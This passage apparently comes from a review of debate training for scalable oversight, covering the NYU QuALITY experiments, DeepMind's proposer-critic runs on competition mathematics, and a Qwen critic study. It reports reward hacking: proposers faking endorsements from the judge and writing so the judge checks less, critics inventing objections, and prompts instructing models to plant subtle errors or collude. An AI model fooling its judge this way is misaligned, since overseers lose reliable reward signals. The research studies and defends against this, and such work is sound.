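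In the interim tests, fine-tuning raised the judge's accuracy from 69% to 74%, and the two tricks stopped working. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability it gave and what turned out to be true, fell from 0.29 to 0.17. Before fine-tuning, it did worse than a judge that always answers 50%, which would score 0.25. Calibration matters for training because the judge's confidence becomes the debater's reward. If the judge is nearly certain every time, a good speech and a slightly better one earn almost the same reward.

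The team fine-tuned Llama 3 as a debater on 2,574 speeches, 564 by people and the rest by GPT-4-Turbo, and on 1,716 examples of ordinary instructions and responses. Sample debates show why this was necessary. In one, the debaters disagreed about whether a man in a story wanted to ask his girlfriend to live with him for a while or to marry him forever. The original Llama addressed an "esteemed judge" and argued, without quoting anything, that the man's panic over a broken lift proved he was serious. After fine-tuning, the model quoted his rehearsed request that she be "provisionally mine", but then repeated its conclusion until it ran out of space.

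### Four verdicts, three comparisons

For the self-play stage, Arnesen and colleagues used a variant of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of outputs for the same prompt and trains the model to make the preferred one more likely. To produce these pairs, the team used branching rollouts, in which one debater, the target, writes two versions of every speech while its opponent writes one.

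Suppose the target writes two opening speeches, A and B, and the opponent's opening is the same in both cases. The debate then splits into two branches, one for each of the target's openings. In each branch, the target writes two second speeches and the opponent writes one, which makes four complete debates. The judge reads all four and states, for each, its confidence that the target's answer is correct. Say it gives 0.75 and 0.65 to the debates that began with A, and 0.65 and 0.35 to those that began with B.

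A second speech appears in only one debate, so its score is the confidence from that debate. An opening speech appears in two, so its score is their average, which is 0.70 for A and 0.50 for B. The tree yields three pairs:

| Pair | Scores | Target preference for the better speech |
|---|---|---|
| Opening A and opening B | 0.70 and 0.50 | 0.80 |
| The two second speeches after A | 0.75 and 0.65 | 0.67 |
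| The two second speeches after B | 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.89 |

Averaging makes the opening speech's score depend on the turns that follow. A bold claim that the opponent can refute in the second turn should score lower than one the opponent can't, although two continuations give only a rough estimate.

Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer, which is false in half the debates. The model therefore learns which of two defences of an answer works better, but never learns from comparing an argument for a true answer with an argument for a false one. Training can help the judge only indirectly, for instance if arguments for true answers improve more than arguments for false ones.

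The researchers built two trees for each of 1,252 questions, one for each side, which gave 7,512 pairs. They trained the model on these pairs and used the improved model to generate another 7,512. They then restarted from the fine-tuned model and trained it on both sets together. Unlike the reinforcement learning described earlier, this method collects verdicts in large batches, so for most of the training the model learns from speeches written by an earlier version of itself.

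### The modified DPO loss

Standard DPO records only which of two speeches is better. It would treat scores of 0.70 and 0.50 just like scores of 0.51 and 0.50, though the second difference is probably noise. Arnesen and colleagues replaced that yes-or-no label with a target preference P:

P = σ(γC₀ − γC₁)

Here C₀ and C₁ are the scores of the two speeches. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into a probability. The constant γ sets how strongly a difference in scores affects P. The team used 7 for debate and 10 for consultancy. For openings A and B, P is σ(7 × 0.2) = σ(1.4), or about 0.80.

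The trained model has a preference of its own, Pθ, which depends on how likely it is to write each speech:

Pθ = σ(β[log(πθ(y₀|x) / πref(y₀|x)) − log(πθ(y₁|x) / πref(y₁|x))])

In this formula:

- x is the prompt, with the story, the question, the assigned answer and the debate so far.
- y₀ and y₁ are the two speeches.
- πθ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training, whose weights are θ, writes speech y in response to x.
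- πref(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage.
- β, set to 0.5, controls how far the model must move away from the frozen copy to express a given preference.

Each ratio measures how much more likely a speech has become since training began. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is:

L = H(P, Pθ) + αS

H is the cross-entropy, −P log Pθ − (1 − P) log(1 − Pθ), which is smallest when the model's preference equals the target. S is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the better speech, which falls as the model becomes more likely to write that speech. Without S, the model could lower H by making both speeches less likely, as long as the worse one fell further. The weight on S, α, is only 0.005.

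When training starts, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and Pθ is 0.5. To reach 0.80, the difference between the two logarithms has to grow to 1.4/0.5, or 2.8. Since e²·⁸ is about 16, speech A must become about 16 times as likely relative to speech B as it was at the start. At that point, the cross-entropy term stops increasing the difference. In standard DPO the target is 1, so the term keeps increasing the difference, though more and more weakly, however slight the judge's preference was.

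The researchers also tried two other ways of turning scores into graded targets. After one round of training, all three graded versions produced clearly better debaters than standard DPO did.

### Stronger debaters and more accurate verdicts

Training made the debater better at winning. In a tournament between versions of the debater, the model that had only been fine-tuned had a win rate of 31%, while the fully trained model had a win rate of 67%. When the two debated each other, the fully trained model won 82.5% of debates.

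The team measured judge accuracy on 433 questions from the hard part of QuALITY, after removing questions that shared a story with the training transcripts. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when it read debates between fully trained models than debates between models that had only been fine-tuned. Neither the judge nor the debaters were rewarded for accurate verdicts in this stage, so this is better evidence than the 2023 experiment.

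The four-point gain is small, equal to about 17 verdicts on 433 questions. Arnesen and colleagues report a p-value below one in a million, which must draw on many debates about the same questions. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gain on these stories, but the result is weaker evidence of a gain on other kinds of text. Accuracy rose with debater skill both on questions where the fine-tuned model could pick the correct answer itself and on those where it could not.

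Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive. The judge believed the consultant 36% of the time before this training and about 50% after it, but was no more accurate with the trained consultants than with the earlier ones.

### What each kind of consultancy isolates

Comparing debate with a lone consultant does not show why debate does better. The debate judge reads two speeches per turn instead of one, and also hears both sides. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating the consultant baseline amounts to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing a single side that is wrong half the time.

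The NYU team responded by adding two stronger baselines to the ordinary version, which they call single consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, the judge evaluates two consultants separately, one for each answer, and the experimenters average the results. Suppose the judge gives answer A an 80% chance after hearing the consultant for A, and answer B a 60% chance after hearing the consultant for B. The second verdict leaves A with 40%, so the average for A is 60%. Both consultants persuaded the judge, but the average favors A because its consultant was more persuasive. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches side by side, as in a debate, but neither consultant trained against an opponent or saw the other's speech.

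| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy | When the fine-tuned model chose correctly | When it chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | Both sides together, from models trained as opponents | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

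Having a case for each answer adds 4 points, which is the gain from single to ensembled consultancy. Letting the judge compare the two cases directly adds 3 more. Only the last 2 points depend on the debaters having trained as opponents or being able to reply to each other. So asking for two opposing speeches gives most of debate's advantage over a single consultant, without any adversarial training. But debate led double consultancy by 3.7 points on the questions that the fine-tuned model got wrong, compared with 0.3 points on the others.

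Those last 2 points still combine the effects of training against an opponent and reading the opponent's first speech. One-turn debates separate these effects because neither model can reply to the other, so debate and double consultancy look the same to the judge. The only difference is whether the models were trained to beat another speech or to convince the judge without an opponent.

In the interim experiments, samarnesen found no significant difference in accuracy between the two (p = 0.38). But only one of the four base models compared had gone through DPO, so this was a weak test of the effect of debate training. The later paper compared one-turn models throughout training. They started out level, but from the halfway point on, every version trained to debate led to more accurate verdicts than every version trained as a consultant. The difference was statistically significant except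 against the final consultant. Training against an opponent therefore seems to improve the speeches even when nobody can reply to them, though that exception makes the evidence fairly thin.

### What the debaters learned

Speeches by the fully trained debater contained 96% more quoted words than those of the fine-tuned model. The trained consultant quoted 70% less, though that figure varied so much that the trend was barely significant. The consultant also grew repetitive, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim hurts a debater because it looks weaker beside an opponent's well-evidenced one, whereas a consultant has no opponent to be compared with.

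Quoting more does not always improve an argument. In the debate about the girlfriend, the trained debater arguing for living together opened with strong evidence, the man's rehearsed speech in which he tells her that he is "temporarily" madly in love. Its opponent, arguing for marriage, ended both speeches with a long passage about the man kicking the lift door, which added quoted words but was irrelevant to the question.

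The researchers also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had no training as a debate judge, and found better evidence that the debaters had learned something general. Debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, so a version that persuaded one judge nearly always persuaded the other to a similar degree. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on the judge used in their training. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo come from the same company and may share weaknesses, so a high correlation does not rule out tricks that fool both.

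Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutation, which is central to the original case for debate, affected the verdicts. Judges were as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn debates, and nearly as accurate after double consultancy, where neither side can answer the other. Either the debaters refuted badly or the judges made no use of good refutations.

The sample debates lend some support to the first explanation. In its second speech, the trained debater arguing for living together accused its opponent of citing a line that was not in the story. It then gave what it called the real line, which matched the opponent's quotation word for word. In much of the other second speeches, the debaters called the opposing argument flawed and repeated their first speech. An 8-billion-parameter model may be too weak to make good use of a second turn.

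Other experiments without training found something similar. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that the number of turns had no significant effect on school mathematics problems, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that removing rebuttals from debates about code and logic puzzles made no measurable difference. Sudhir and colleagues caution that their problems may have been too simple, since in the theory extra turns help only with harder classes of problem. Rebuttals might also matter during training even if they add nothing for the judge afterwards, because expecting a reply can discourage debaters from making weak claims.

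### A judge who lacks the story

In the NYU experiment, the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was much more capable than the debaters and lacked only the text. The experiment therefore tested whether training helps a small model select passages for a strong reader. Helping a weak judge follow an expert's reasoning is a different problem. For example, showing a person the relevant page may not help them supervise a system that understands physics better than they do.

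According to Michael, certified quotations also gave the judge some ground truth. A debater could misread a line but could not pass off an invented one as verified, so even a judge that didn't know what happened in the story had some facts to rely on. Many disputes lack such a check, and there may be no equivalent for a step in a proof or a claim about an experiment.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites earlier work in which debate's advantage shrank once judges could see the passage, and suggests that some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than from better checking of arguments. Michael, one of the NYU researchers, notes that debate did not show positive results in DeepMind tests that had no hidden text and used broad knowledge and graduate-level science questions.

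In more recent work, the benefit of debate depended on who was judging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, with no source text hidden from the judge. The study was designed so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve with a single consultant. Model judges showed no comparable gain in most settings. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that just missed statistical significance.

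These debaters had no debate training, so the study did not measure what training would add. Its results weaken the assumption that a gain measured with a story hidden from the judge carries over to a model judge that must weigh the reasoning itself. This matters because most debate training relies on model judges.

Michael also notes that the NYU experiment made a supervisor more accurate, whereas debate training aims to make the model more accurate. A more accurate judge rewards the model more for arguing the true side. When copies of one model debate both sides and the judge is right 77% of the time, the true side wins 77% of debates and the false side wins 23%. A model free to choose its side would therefore gain 54 percentage points in win rate by choosing the true one. The NYU debaters could not act on that incentive because their sides were assigned. Kenton and colleagues have since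 trained models that do choose, on mathematics problems that the judge can read in full.

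## Training a proposer against a critic

A proposer that picks its own answer can earn more reward by being right if the judge favours correct answers. Kenton and colleagues tested whether that incentive lasts through long training. They trained the same starting model in three ways: with ordinary RLAIF, with debate against an adversarial critic, and with RLVR, where an answer key replaced the judge. Carro and colleagues call the result the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with RLAIF.

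The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The researchers randomly assigned half the problems to training and the other half to validation, which tests the model on problems it never trains on.

The researchers trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The researchers wanted this arrangement because they expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the training of the next.

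### One training step

For each problem, the training program picks one turn at random to train on. In a debate with only a solution and a critique, about half of each batch therefore trains the model as proposer and half as critic. Only the prompt differs between the two roles. The proposer's prompt includes a warning that an opponent will look for any error, and that the judge may be less capable and will rely on the explanation.

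Suppose the program picks the solution turn for the problem of the nine letters, where the correct answer is 704 and the tempting wrong one is 128. The model writes four solutions. It then acts as critic and writes one critique of each, and the judge votes eight times on each of the four debates. The votes might look like this:

| Final answer | Votes for the proposer | Proposer's reward | Critic's reward | Proposer's reward minus the average |
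|---|---|---|---|---|
| 704 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| 704 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 0.375 | +0.125 |
| 128 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| 128 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

If each reward is compared with the average, as is common, the update makes the first two solutions more likely and the last two less likely. The critiques in these four debates affect the rewards, but the update does not train the model on them. Kenton and colleagues call this method "prefix-then-diverge" because the turns before the chosen one form a fixed prefix and the debate branches from there.

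As the table shows, attempts at one problem in this training can end in different answers, so an update can favour a correct answer over a wrong one. The NYU training could not do this because it only compared speeches for the same answer.

Sampling the judge eight times reduces noise. If the judge is equally likely to vote either way, a single vote has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the average of eight independent votes has a standard deviation of about 0.18. But averaging does not remove errors that the judge makes every time, and those are the errors a model can learn to exploit.

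The researchers instruct the judge to decide only whether the final answer is correct and to ignore persuasive language. They warn it that the critic will look for flaws even in a correct solution. They also tell it to reject any solution that cites an advanced result without proving it, because the proposer might invent theorems. The researchers penalise responses in the wrong format and limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, because critics without a limit overwhelmed the judge.

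The critic has an advantage because it moves second and can fit its attack to the solution it has just read. The proposer has to write a solution that will hold up against any attack. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues see this partly as debate working as intended, since only an overwhelmingly convincing solution will do well.

### Measuring the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient

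To track the judge, the researchers sort its verdicts into four groups. A true positive (TP) is a correct solution that the judge accepts, and a false negative (FN) is a correct solution that it rejects. A false positive (FP) is a wrong solution that it accepts, and a true negative (TN) is a wrong solution that it rejects. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines the four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

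In this example, 75 of 100 solutions are correct. The second column below shows a judge early in training, and the third shows the same judge after the proposer has become more convincing but no more accurate.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted (TP) | 70 | 74 |
| Correct and rejected (FN) | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong and accepted (FP) | 10 | 21 |
| Wrong and rejected (TN) | 15 | 4 |
| Proposer's win rate | 80% | 95% |
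| Judge accuracy | 85% | 78% |
| MCC | 0.58 | 0.29 |

For the early judge, the numerator is 70 × 15 − 10 × 5 = 1,000. The denominator is the square root of 80 × 75 × 25 × 20, or about 1,732, so its MCC is 0.58. The later judge still gets 78% of its verdicts right, mainly because most of the solutions are correct and it accepts nearly everything. Its MCC has halved because it now rejects only 4 of the 25 wrong solutions.

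The coefficient can also be negative, down to −1 when every verdict is wrong. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it over accuracy, which overstates performance when one group is much larger than the other. For a judge that accepts everything, the formula gives 0/0, and they show that 0 is a sensible value to use.

The MCC is positive exactly when the judge accepts a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones (a > b), which is also when a proposer gains from being right. It falls when a proposer talks the judge into accepting wrong answers or a critic talks the judge into rejecting correct ones, so it can detect manipulation by either player. Kenton and colleagues therefore define reward hacking as a fall in the MCC during training.

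This definition is a little too broad. A better solver's remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to spot, so the MCC could fall somewhat even if nobody were exploiting the judge. A falling MCC is much clearer evidence of exploitation when the reward is rising and accuracy is falling at the same time.

### A slightly higher peak that lasted longer

In the RLAIF runs, the proposer's accuracy rose at first and then declined, while its reward kept rising and the judge's MCC steadily fell. In the debate runs, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and then held.

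| Training method | Number of runs | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.3% |

RLVR serves as a rough upper limit, because its reward is never wrong about the final answer. Kenton and colleagues ask how much of the distance between RLAIF and that limit debate makes up:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

This percentage is less certain than it looks because it is a ratio of two small differences. The RLVR figure comes from a single run, and the lower end of its 95% interval is about 75.9%. If that were the true value, debate would have recovered about two thirds of the gap. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

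The researchers consider the stability more important than the two extra points. A developer who trains a model on work with no answer key can watch the reward but not the accuracy. In the RLAIF runs, the reward kept rising after accuracy had started to fall, so it would not show the developer when to stop. The researchers found the 72.6% peak by checking against the reference answers. Without those answers, a developer would probably train past the peak and end up with a worse model. In the debate runs, stopping too late reduced accuracy much less.

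Some of this stability may have another explanation. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value. Only half of each batch trained the solution turn. The debate proposer therefore learned less per step and may have had less opportunity to learn how to fool the judge. But it reached a higher peak in mathematics than the RLAIF proposer, which suggests that slower learning is not the full explanation. A baseline run at the lower learning rate would help test this, but Kenton and colleagues do not report one.

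### How the unopposed proposer won votes

The solution to the problem of the nine letters, which included invented remarks from the critic and the judge, was typical of the RLAIF runs. About 90% of solutions contained such impersonation by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The proposer's prompt mentions both a judge and an opponent, which may have led to the impersonation. The proposer also wrote in an authoritative tone, relied heavily on mathematical shortcuts, and sometimes declared that the problem itself was flawed.

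The judge's written evaluations also changed, although its weights were frozen. They shrank from about 3,000 words to about 500 and became more superficial. The judge tended to repeat the proposer's steps and accept claims the proposer had not justified. Since only the solutions had changed, the proposer must have learned to write in a way that made the judge check less. The instruction to ignore persuasive language did not prevent this.

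In the debate runs with the same judge, the proposer did not show the same hacking behaviour late in training, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The judge kept working through solutions step by step. Kenton and colleagues do not know exactly why. They guess that the peak was higher because the judge stayed accurate, which let the model keep learning mathematics instead of turning to persuasion.

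In one debate about two thirds of the way through training, the critic caught a subtle error, as its designers had hoped it would. The task was to find the smallest possible product of two expressions in x, y and z that add up to 8. The proposer derived a lower bound for one of the expressions, assumed that the expression could reach it, and gave an answer of about 15.86. The critic objected that no positive numbers reach that bound. The judge checked the objection, agreed with it and ruled for the critic. The true minimum is about 15.97, so the answer was wrong by less than 1%, and a judge reading the solution alone could easily have let it pass.

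### Checking that both players learned

A flat reward in self-play can hide improvement on both sides, as in the NYU experiment. It can also mean that the players are cycling through the same strategies without improving, as players of rock, paper, scissors might if each kept switching to whatever beat the other's last move.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the proposer and critic each improved during training by making saved versions of them debate each other. In a run with a 100-word limit on critiques, they matched each saved proposer with critics from 5% of the training run earlier and 5% later. The proposer has improved if a later version wins more often against the same critic, and the critic has improved if a later version holds the same proposer to fewer wins.

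The proposer improved for about the first 40% of training, and validation accuracy levelled off at the same point. The critic improved for only about the first 25%. Neither made consistent progress after the 40% mark. The researchers saw no clear sign of cycling, but comparisons between versions from nearby points in training could miss a slow cycle.

The critic stopped improving early, which may help explain why debate stayed below RLVR, though Kenton and colleagues say they have no detailed explanation for the plateau. When they trained a critic with ground truth to classify solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well, so the model was capable of better criticism than it learned through debate.

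### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The standard judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own, so it did not depend entirely on the debate. To test one that did, the researchers turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. They then compared RLAIF, debate with a critique, and debate with a critique and a rebuttal.

The judge's MCC held up best with the rebuttal, less well with only a critique, and worst with the proposer alone. The proposer's validation accuracy followed the same order. In preliminary experiments with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal had not helped, presumably because a critique was already enough to keep the judge accurate.

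The debate about 529 came from one of these runs. The judge had no room to redo the calculus, but the rebuttal gave it a reason to dismiss the critic's empty objection.

The proposer reached almost the same accuracy with the weakened judge and a rebuttal as with the standard judge and only a critique. The weakened judge's MCC was lower from the start but fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast a judge gets worse may matter more than how good it is at the start, although a lower MCC does slow learning. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which even a small gap between a and b rewards the right answer, so a mediocre judge can still train a proposer if it doesn't get worse. Even a good judge will eventually reward the wrong thing if the proposer gradually learns to fool it.

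The proposer learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic in its rebuttals. The researchers count the better verdicts and better first solutions as tentative evidence in favour of extra turns, but say the behaviour in the later turns was not what they had hoped for.

### Prompts that told the players to mislead

In another set of runs, the researchers prompted the proposer to solve the problem correctly in private, then introduce one subtle mistake that changed the final answer and present the result as sincere work. In some runs with the weakened judge, they also told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict, defending bad solutions and attacking good ones.

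At first the proposer followed its instructions clumsily. One problem was to find the smallest whole number n for which n and its second to eighth roots, all rounded down, are different. The proposer tried five cases, found that its method failed in every one, and then answered 1024 without explanation. The seventh and eighth roots of 1024 both round down to 2, and the judge rejected the answer. In other solutions, the proposer revealed in its visible text that it was supposed to be wrong.

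As training continued, the proposer stopped following the prompt and solved the problems instead. Accuracy started much lower than in the ordinary runs, but each method's peak was similar to its peak in those runs. With the standard judge, debate still had an advantage over RLAIF. When both players had misleading prompts and the judge was weak, the proposer reached roughly the same peak as in ordinary debate. The judge's verdicts were worse, however, because the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them.

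Kenton and colleagues think the proposer dropped the instruction to be wrong because solving a problem correctly is an easier way to win than defending a planted mistake. The reward from a judge that favours correct answers overrode the instruction. But much of the recovery did not require a critic, since RLAIF with the standard judge also overcame the prompt. With the weakened judge, the misled RLAIF proposer spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the prompt, then began to hack the judge.

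The researchers describe this as a fairly mild test, because a prompt is much easier to override than a tendency acquired in training. Brown, Kirch and colleagues later studied models that had been trained to underperform before debate training. These models recovered more slowly with weaker judges in one experiment and with longer debates in another. Debate also depends on both players trying to win. In the blog post, Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. They hope to avoid this by starting debate training before a model is misaligned enough to collude.

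### Why persuasion carries over to new problems

In every kind of run, models earned more reward on training problems than on validation problems, but the difference was much larger for RLVR than for RLAIF or debate. The smaller difference may be a warning here, although it normally means that what a model has learned also works on problems it has not seen.

The researchers repeated the RLAIF and RLVR runs with only a fifth of the training problems. The RLVR model learned those problems faster but did worse on validation, which is consistent with partial memorisation. The gap between training and validation reward also grew under RLAIF, but by less. The researchers conclude that learning to convince or fool a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. They tentatively suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same whatever the question, while each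 mathematical technique helps with only some problems. For instance, a model can add a fake endorsement from the judge to the end of any solution.

If they are right, a few training problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model a habit that it then applies everywhere. Best-of-N experiments cannot measure this effect. Kenton and colleagues worry more broadly that a coding agent that earns reward by rewriting the tests it is supposed to pass might learn that any means of reaching a goal is acceptable. They work on debate mainly to prevent such mistakes in the reward, rather than to train models on special datasets about honesty.

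### Simpler methods that failed, and what debate costs

Kenton and colleagues tried two simpler changes to RLAIF that might have worked as well as adding a critic. In the first, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and chose the one it considered better, which received a reward of 1 while the other received 0. They hoped that seeing a correct solution would make a wrong one less convincing. But the proposer learned to hack this judge faster than in ordinary RLAIF, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons unrelated to correctness.

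In the second, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps so that the judge could check each one. Accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that following the format diverted the model's effort from the mathematics. Theoretical protocols that ask the proposer to write out every step may face the same problem, although this experiment had no critic to identify a faulty step.

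In preliminary runs, debate did no better than RLAIF when the judge could declare a draw or when the critic did not learn. The researchers studied these variants in less detail than the main comparison, but the results show that the benefit depends on the design of the debate, and that adding a second speaker to the transcript is not enough.

The design that worked needs more training steps than RLAIF to reach its peak performance, and each debate requires the model to write a critique as well as a solution. The two roles share weights, so learning one can interfere with the other, but separate models would take twice the memory. The software is also more complicated, and the training is harder to get right. The finished model takes no more compute to run, because the critic and judge are used only during training.

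### What competition mathematics leaves open

Every problem in the study had a single correct answer that a program could check. This made it possible to detect reward hacking, but debate is meant for tasks without such a check. A judge assessing an open-ended research plan may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. For future experiments on such tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger model that takes no part in the training as a substitute for ground truth.

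Accuracy in this study also refers only to final answers, so a proposer that reaches the right number through bad reasoning still counts as correct, as it would in RLVR. This makes judging a debate harder, because when the critic finds a real flaw in the reasoning, the judge still has to decide whether the final answer is wrong, and may have to solve the problem itself. In the debate about the smallest product, the judge tried several ways of finding the true minimum, failed, and then reasoned that an answer based on a false step must be false. It was right that time, but a flawed argument can still end in a correct answer. Much of the theoretical appeal of debate is that the judge should only have to check one small point, and rewarding final answers partly removes that advantage.

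The judge and the players also had similar architectures and training data, and the proposer finished only about 8 percentage points ahead of what the judge model could solve alone. A person supervising a far more capable system would make different mistakes and would know much less of what the system knows. Kenton and colleagues reply that a previous-generation model may well be the judge in practice, in which case their experiment resembles the real situation more closely. This argument applies to a modest difference in ability between one generation and the next. The runs with the weakened judge extend it somewhat, but that judge had less room to think, which is different from facing a problem it could not understand with any amount of thinking.

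## How trained critics win without being right

The critic in debate training earns 1 − r, so its reward rises whenever the judge rejects an answer, right or wrong. It can earn that reward honestly by finding the mistake in a wrong answer, but when the answer is right, it can only concede, quibble about something that doesn't affect the answer, or invent an objection. Suppose the judge gives a correct solution seven votes out of eight after a concession, but only five after an invented objection. The critic earns 0.125 for conceding and 0.375 for inventing, so the update makes invented objections more likely. Nothing later in training corrects this, because the reward doesn't depend on the ground truth.

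The problem grows as the proposer improves. When three quarters of the solutions are correct, three quarters of the critic's training is on solutions with no mistake that matters. At 95%, only one solution in twenty can train it to criticise honestly.

Instructions don't keep critics from becoming adversarial during training. Kenton and colleagues compared a prompt that asked the critic to be an honest broker with one that told it never to suggest that a solution was correct, even if it could find nothing wrong. After training, both prompts produced the same adversarial, nitpicking critic. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end.

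### Better answers and worse verdicts

A smaller experiment in 2026, run at about the same time as DeepMind's, provides the clearest record of a critic taking over. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B in one set of runs and the same Qwen model in another. The problems came from the two hardest of the five levels of MATH, a standard set of competition questions.

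The team tested two lengths of debate. The shorter one had a solution and a critique. The longer one added a reply from the proposer and a second turn for the critic, so the critic spoke last in both. For comparison, the team also trained one proposer with RLVR and another that addressed the judge with no critic. It called the latter setup consultancy, although this consultant chose its own answer. Each training step used eight debates on each of 64 problems, and a run of 100 steps cost about $250.

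The team expected RLVR to do best, debate second, and consultancy worst. Proposer accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. The methods finished in the expected order with the Llama judge, but were hard to tell apart with the Qwen judge. The Qwen judge could already separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could add little.

In the longer debates, the Llama judge's accuracy fell steeply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The same thing happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and less severely.

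The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeating that it was incomplete or fell short of a proof. That charge fits almost any worked solution, since few prove every step. In the longer debates, the critic also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then attack in its final turn. By then the proposer had used its only rebuttal on a critique that found nothing wrong, so it could not reply.

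The team blamed this on the rules of the game, under which the critic always spoke last and had no incentive to be honest. Because the behaviour appeared with both judges, the team expects it with other models and tasks too.

Kenton and colleagues point to the choice of problems as a cause. The Qwen model could solve most of them before training, which they think is why the team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words). Easy problems also leave a critic few real mistakes to find. But easy problems can't be the whole explanation, because critics also took over in DeepMind's early runs, where the problems were much harder for the model.

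The evidence for the rise in accuracy is weaker than the evidence for the change in the critic. The team plotted runs from a single random seed, though it says its other experiments were consistent with them. It had hoped for a positive result and had put more work into the debate prompts than into the consultancy prompt. Some debate prompts included a note about seeking the truth, and the team didn't test the effect of leaving it out. It also didn't do a run with an untrained critic, so the results can't show that training the critic helped. The team calls the results signs of life and makes no claim about which method is better.

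### How a bad judge can still teach

A proposer can learn from a judge that rejects most correct answers, because what matters is the gap between a, the judge's acceptance rate for correct answers, and b, its acceptance rate for wrong ones. The numbers below are invented and assume that 80% of solutions are correct.

| | a | b | Gain from being right (a − b) | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
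| Trusting judge, no critic | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 80% |
| Harsh critic | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 58% |
| Harsher critic | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 28% |
| Critic that always wins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

The trusting judge is right 80% of the time only because most of the solutions are correct. A harsh critic makes the judge's verdicts worse, but it also makes the proposer gain five times as much from being right. Something like this may have happened with the Llama judge, where debate produced better proposers than consultancy even though the verdicts got worse.

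If the critic keeps getting more persuasive, the gap closes again. Learning can stall before the gap reaches zero, because the Qwen team's update compares the eight debates on a problem with one another. If the critic wins all eight, every solution earns the same reward and the proposer learns nothing. With one yes-or-no verdict per debate, eight correct solutions all lose 43% of the time when a is 0.10 and 92% of the time when a is 0.01.

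The gap could also turn negative if false objections to correct solutions worked better than true objections to wrong ones. A short, correct solution gives the critic more missing steps to object to than a long, wrong one that spells everything out. The proposer would then learn to write long solutions whether or not they were correct.

How far a run gets along this path seems to depend on how free the critic is and how long training lasts. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs with no limit on the critic's visible output. Accuracy was still rising in the Qwen experiment, but those runs were short, and the judge was already getting worse. I would not expect the rise to last through much longer training against the same critic, though nobody has tested this.

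A developer who keeps only the proposer's first answer might accept bad verdicts as long as the answers improve. But bad verdicts still matter for two reasons. A developer can normally test the judge occasionally on problems with known answers and treat a fall in accuracy as a warning. With a critic like this one, judge accuracy falls even while the proposer is improving, so the fall is hard to interpret. Kenton and colleagues also suggest sometimes running the full debate after deployment to catch bad behaviour, but a critic that condemns everything can't help with that.

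### A critic that knows the answer still has to be believed

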